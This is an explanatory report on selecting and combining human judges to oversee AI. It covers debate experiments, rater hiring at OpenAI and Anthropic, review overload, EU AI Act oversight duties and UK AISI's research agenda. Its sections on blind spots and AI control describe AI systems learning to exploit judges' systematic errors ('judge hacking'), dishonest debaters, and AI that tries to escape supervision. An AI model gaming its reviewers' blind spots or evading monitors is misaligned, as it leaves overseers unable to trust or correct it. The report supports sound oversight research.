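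Judges' skill seemed to matter far more in consultancies with an AI than in debates between people. Michael and colleagues' statistical estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation below the average would be right in 79% of debates between people, and a judge one standard deviation above it in 90%. In AI consultancies, the figures are 52% and 97%. This may be because a debater's opponent helps bring out the evidence, while a judge in a consultancy has to press the consultant for it. About half of judges' mistakes with human consultants came from failing to get the key passage. But the estimate for AI consultancy rests on only 76 sessions. The statistical model also treated debate as the baseline and could only add variation in the other settings, so it was bound to show the smallest differences between judges in debate.

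Some of the mistakes judges made in debates look avoidable. A quarter of these mistakes came after the judge stopped at a single round, before either side could answer the other. A rule requiring a second round would prevent such early stops without the need to find better judges.

### Deferring to an AI that is usually right

A judge in a consultancy experiment has good reason to be suspicious, because the consultant is wrong half the time. Real AI systems are right more often, which makes their mistakes harder to catch. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online.

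GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the participants ended up right 73% to 74% of the time. They would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. Even when GPT-4 was wrong, they trusted its answer more after their research than before. Some had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers, but these didn't improve their accuracy. For the answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

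The experiment gives little reason to expect that superjudges can be found for such questions. Participants' scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, and luck alone would produce about 6 if everyone were equally skilled. When people mostly defer to the same AI, their scores are weak evidence of who would catch its mistakes.

*Confirmation bias* also reanalyses an influential 2022 experiment, led by Samuel Bowman, in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants were most accurate when they hadn't talked to the model. Many may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy raises accuracy, but people using it catch only mistakes about things they already know. As the AI's knowledge overtakes the judge's, the judge defers more often and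 eventually accepts everything the AI says.

A judge may reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that oversight researchers usually check whether a judge rejected a faulty answer but rarely whether the judge found the real fault. It presents problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the faulty solutions. One part of the programming set contains arguments that give the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors. A judge persuaded by such an argument would get full marks for the verdict while being wrong about the errors.

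Recchia and colleagues used the material mainly to test AI models, but a company could use it to test human judges. The company would need to ask the judges both whether to reject each answer and what is wrong with it. If a judge rejects an answer for the wrong reason, the AI may learn to avoid whatever the judge complained about and keep the real fault.

### How training finds blind spots

If a reviewer always misses one kind of error, an AI can get that error approved every time. Training makes whatever the judges approve more common, so the AI can learn to make such errors without intending to deceive anyone. If the reviewer instead misses 10% of errors at random, the AI has little to gain from any particular kind of error, because it will be caught nine times out of ten.

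In an invented example, an AI can use ten kinds of misleading argument. Strong reviewers catch 90% of the arguments of nine kinds and none of the tenth. Weaker reviewers catch 70% of the arguments of nine kinds and miss one kind every time. Panels of three reviewers decide by majority, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent except on the kinds they always miss.

| Reviewers | Catch rate with all ten kinds equally common | Catch rate once the AI uses only the kind that works best |
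|---|---|---|
| One strong reviewer | 81% | 0% |
| Three strong, same blind spot | 87% | 0% |
| Three weaker, different blind spots | 70% | 49% |
| Three strong, different blind spots | 92% | 81% |

The three strong reviewers with the same blind spot catch far more than the weaker panel before the AI is trained, but they catch nothing afterward. Their average accuracy was measured on a mix of arguments that the AI no longer uses.

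Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call this kind of exploitation "judge hacking". Their 2026 paper, cited by Carro and colleagues, shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning with a weaker AI as judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, debate training led to less exploitation of flawed rewards than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Debate may therefore make judges harder to exploit, though debaters can still learn to do it.

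Carro and colleagues' own experiments don't cover this danger. Their debaters defended statements the researchers assigned, and had no chance to learn from the judges' mistakes. An AI in training could learn from them, and could also look for the questions and arguments on which its judges are weakest.

This also applies to the panels' weights. In the experiments, judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, against 61% for all judgments in the same sample, so confidence was a useful guide. But consultancy raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. Training an AI on confidence-weighted votes could teach it to do this too.

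### A diverse jury or a few good judges?

The main argument for a diverse jury is that an AI can't win simply by exploiting one person's weakness. Asking one judge repeatedly corrects only random error, as Geoffrey Irving points out in his post on systematic human errors, but a jury can also outvote consistent errors if its members make different ones.

A small elite panel may be worse in this respect than a random one. If a company selects judges with a single test, it gets people who are good at catching the errors in that test. Selecting people who agree with one another is even riskier, because it can remove the only person who sees a particular fault. The selected judges may then take the same training and learn one another's habits. This is still only an argument, because none of these debate experiments compared an elite panel with a varied one while an AI trained against both.

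The closest evidence on diversity comes from AI judges. Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to start with the right general belief and others with the wrong one, then had them discuss a debate in panels of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels that mixed different models and invented personalities. In panels made up of copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave up the correct answer about 17% of the time when they were right and switched to it about 9% of the time when they were wrong. In the mixed panels, they gave it up 11% of the time and switched to it 28% of the time. The mixed panels varied both the models and the personalities, so the experiment can't show which mattered. AI models also don't necessarily share blind spots in the way people do.

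A jury of poor judges, however, is no protection, because voting makes a group worse if its members are usually wrong and make independent mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' human experiments, panels in which most members had the wrong belief reached only 44% accuracy after the debate, compared with 86% for the other panels, and recruiting more people with the same false belief wouldn't have helped.

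A few good judges can also spend longer on each case, and a company can afford to train them and tell them when they were wrong. Michael and colleagues propose recruiting skilled judges who aren't experts in the subject, giving them regular feedback, and training an AI judge on their verdicts. The AI judge would then supervise the debaters' training. This would require far fewer people than having humans judge every debate, but the AI judge could copy the human judges' blind spots and add its own. Michael and colleagues therefore want people to keep checking it as the debaters improve.

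The invented example suggests a compromise in which a company requires a minimum level of skill and then chooses reviewers who miss different errors. It could look for them among people who catch errors that its best reviewers miss, even if those people score lower overall. As training proceeds, it would also have to retest everyone, using new arguments from the current AI on questions with known answers.

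Diversity among judges can't help with errors that they all make. For questions on which no available jury is good enough, Irving and Askell suggest giving up on an answer. Developers would stop the AI from pretending to answer, and train judges to recognise when a question is beyond them.

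## How do companies, regulators and researchers choose judges of AI today?

Companies that train AI on people's ratings have to hire raters before they know who rates well. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of how they had chosen their raters, and their approaches were nearly opposite.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic picked raters in 2022

OpenAI needed people to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. It recruited candidates through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a four-part screening process.

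| What candidates did | How OpenAI assessed them | Approximate cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political material | Agreement with the researchers' labels | 75% |
| Ranked several answers to the same request | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Wrote their own answers to sensitive requests | Average score from the researchers, from 1 to 7 | 6 |
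| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech | Researchers' judgment | None |

The researchers worked from anonymised results. They treated the cutoffs as flexible and made the final choice subjectively.

The first two parts reward agreement with OpenAI's staff. This makes sense if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, but a candidate who notices a problem that the researchers missed will lose marks. The result of a short test would also depend heavily on luck. Suppose candidates compare 40 pairs of answers and must agree with the researchers on at least 30 to pass. Someone who would agree 70% of the time in the long run has about a 31% chance of passing, and someone who would agree 80% of the time has about a 16% chance of failing.

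A high score also applies only to the instructions in force at the time. While OpenAI was collecting training data, it told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. A rater who followed both sets of instructions perfectly would have ranked some answers differently the second time.

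Anthropic selected raters for their writing and did not filter them by agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) explains that the company's researchers expected people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the AI to be better judges of its answers. They began with American workers who held the "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks. They then read samples of the most active workers' conversations and kept a list of the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They banned a small number of people for very poor work. They hoped that a large, diverse set of ratings would be about as useful as a smaller set that they had checked more carefully.

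When the researchers later compared their own choices with the raters', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. This figure doesn't directly measure the raters' accuracy, which can be estimated if one answer in each pair really is better and the two groups make mistakes independently. If the groups were equally accurate, each would be right about three-quarters of the time. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the raters would be right only about 66% of the time. If the two groups had different ideas of what is helpful, neither estimate of the raters' accuracy means much.

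Anthropic's raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, although the company had told them that lying isn't helpful. Anthropic hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking, and writing well is no evidence that someone will check links. OpenAI's screening didn't directly measure how well candidates caught factual errors either.

Both accounts are now old, so they are a poor guide to how either company hires today. Developers now often have an AI do the ranking. Coyne calls this a major trend, since early studies found that it worked about as well as human ratings and it costs much less. In Anthropic's version, called constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and an AI applies them to a model's answers. Human judgment then matters mainly in choosing the principles, and a mistake there can affect every rating.

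### More code than people can review

AI has also increased the amount of work that people have to check. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the company doesn't define a "contribution". Engineers there increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

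According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a colleague needed half an hour to review an engineer's daily output in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much code at the same pace would take 22.5 hours. A reviewer with four hours a day could read less than a fifth of it. The actual review time may be shorter, because some code is routine and automated tests catch some mistakes. The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how much of it anyone reads, or how many of its errors reviewers catch.

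Anthropic also warned investors that its measurements of AI progress lag, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. The company doesn't expect Claude to be able to build its own successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a simple model of how review breaks down. Proper review is possible only if:

number of items × review time per item ≤ reviewers' available time

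The left-hand side is the review load. If this load grows by a fixed percentage each year while an organisation adds the same number of reviewers each year, the load will eventually exceed the available reviewing time, however large the initial margin. The table applies Naito's formula to an organisation that starts with twice as much reviewing time as it needs.

| Growth in load per year | What the organisation does | Years until load exceeds reviewing time |
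|---|---|---|
| 30% | Nothing | 2.6 |
| 30% | Adds 10% of its original staff each year | 3.9 |
| 30% | Doubles its staff at the start | 5.3 |
| 15% | Halves the growth in load, hires nobody | 5.0 |

Doubling the staff adds only 2.6 years, about as many as halving the growth rate without hiring anyone. Staffing can keep up with the load indefinitely only if it grows by at least the same percentage.

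The growth rates here are invented, and Naito's analysis also rests on assumed figures. Naito was writing about patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit work and no automatic check can show whether it is sound. A software company, by contrast, can tell its agents to produce less. Still, research that Naito cites suggests that cutting review time does harm. Patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

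Managers may not notice the harm, because they see only the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors and reviewers catch 40. Output and errors then double, and the rushed reviewers catch only half of the 100 errors. The number caught rises from 40 to 50, which looks like progress, but the number missed rises from 10 to 50. Managers could detect the fall in the catch rate by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

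### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Examples include systems that screen job applicants or grade exams. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, remain aware that they may trust it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

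Neither article specifies how much competence is "necessary" or how an employer should test for it. England's breast screening programme, by contrast, has a minimum caseload and regular test sets for its readers. Under the AI Act, an employer could try to meet the requirement with a training course and never check whether its overseers catch errors.

The Act does contain one rule about pooling judgments. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 forbids the user to act on the match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Suppose each person confirms 90% of correct matches and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 81% of correct matches and only 1% of false ones. The rule therefore leads to more missed matches but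 far fewer false accusations, which is a sensible trade when a mistake could lead to an innocent person's arrest. The protection is weaker if the same resemblance misleads both people.

The original 2024 law set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as hiring and exam grading, the rules would then apply from December 2027 at the latest.

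Competence and authority may also not be enough. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, draw on a framework by Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can intervene.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise a risk and reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they are in a fit state to act, and not exhausted, for instance.
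- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly.

In Article 26, authority roughly corresponds to causal power, and competence and training to epistemic access. Neither article mentions motivation. A test of how well someone separates good items from bad mainly measures epistemic access, although tired or bored people will also do worse on it.

Faas and colleagues held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, or checking that borderline cases were fair. Some preferred to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which could leave the AI's worst mistakes uncorrected.

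Workshop participants wanted clear responsibilities, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful role in the work, and contact with other overseers. The workshops were small and explored people's experiences, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors. An employer could give overseers contact with each other and still keep their judgments independent by having them compare notes only after recording their verdicts.

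### Open questions for researchers

UK AISI has published a research agenda on human supervision for its Alignment Project. It treats combining ratings as a design problem, where the developer knows people's weaknesses and has to turn their verdicts into a training signal that improves the AI. The agenda assumes that every output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover, so it doesn't cover disputes that come purely from different values.

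A developer could weight ratings by confidence, giving less weight either to the particular ratings a person is unsure about or to everyone whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The difference matters when someone is overconfident. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. Two report 70% confidence, and the third always reports 90%. If the developer treats these figures as accurate and uses the logarithm of the odds as the weight, the overconfident rater gets 2.20 and the others get 0.85 each. The overconfident rater then wins every disagreement, even when the other two agree. If the developer based the weights on the raters' records instead, each rater would get 0.85 and the majority would win.

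The agenda also covers whether pooling several people's ratings helps, and whether raters should discuss their preferences first. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiments, weighting votes by confidence worked little better than a simple majority, and group discussion didn't help. But they didn't use the votes to train an AI, which is the use UK AISI most wants to understand. Huang and colleagues did train models and mostly got better results, but they adjusted for raters' estimated reliability, not their confidence.

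Giving raters more time may improve each rating, but it also means fewer ratings. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time after one minute and 75% of the time after five. If five people each spend a minute and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict will be right about 76% of the time, so one person thinking for five minutes does no better. If the five tend to make the same mistakes, the single careful rater is better. UK AISI suggests that people should decide quickly on very easy and very hard cases and save their time for those in between, and asks whether raters of AI do this.

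Part of the agenda concerns AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI could do even if it is trying to escape supervision. Automated filters would look for suspicious actions, and a person would usually have to confirm any response with significant drawbacks. These human auditors would have a difficult task, because nearly everything they see would be harmless, the code might be unfamiliar, and some of the evidence might be too sensitive to show them. UK AISI wants experiments on such auditors, and proposes testing people on real security flaws in code they don't know. The tests could also reveal how much auditors differ in skill, if each person sees enough flaws.

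### Objections to relying on a few skilled judges

A small panel can't represent the public well. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of five will have no member from that group 59% of the time, and selecting for test scores could make the panel even less representative. Large companies' raters haven't been representative either. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise.

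How serious this is depends on the judges' purpose. Coyne distinguishes a representative panel, which mirrors the population, from a diverse one, which contains a wide range of relevant differences. A panel that measures public opinion or puts it into effect should be representative. A panel that looks for harm needs diversity more, because people in a particular situation may see dangers that others overlook. Neither quality is essential for checking a calculation. A company can also have one group write the principles for judging and another judge apply them. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variation on constitutional AI, an outside group chosen partly for its representativeness writes the principles that the AI applies. Skilled human judges could also apply such principles, though they would still have some discretion in interpreting them.

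Overload is a more immediate problem. Five reviewers who each work four hours a day and spend six minutes on each item can check 200 items a day. If an AI produces 10,000, they will see 2%. The best reviewers will soon tire and do poor work if they are sent everything, so a company should save them for disputed or dangerous cases and leave the rest to other reviewers or automated checks. It should also measure their catch rates both early and late in a shift. Under this arrangement, the best reviewers will never see errors that nobody else flagged, but sending them a small random sample of approved items would reveal some of these.

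Skilled judges cost more to find and hire. Anthropic found that hourly pay on Upwork made it easier to encourage very high-quality work, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of its datasets. The extra expense is worthwhile if missed errors do enough harm. Suppose 5% of items contain an error, and a skilled judge catches 80% of these errors while an ordinary one catches 60%, with the same false alarm rate. The skilled judge then catches one more error per 100 items. If that judge costs £50 more per 100 items, the company gains when a missed error would cost it more than £50, which is likely for medical advice or security code.

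A company that depends on a few people is vulnerable if they leave, share a blind spot or come under pressure to approve something. Hiring many people doesn't necessarily prevent this dependence. When Anthropic looked for its most active workers, it found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of its data. They had gained this influence by doing the most work rather than by passing a test of judgment. Whether or not a company selects for skill, it can reduce these risks by limiting the share of verdicts that comes from any one person, keeping tested replacements available and rotating people between tasks.
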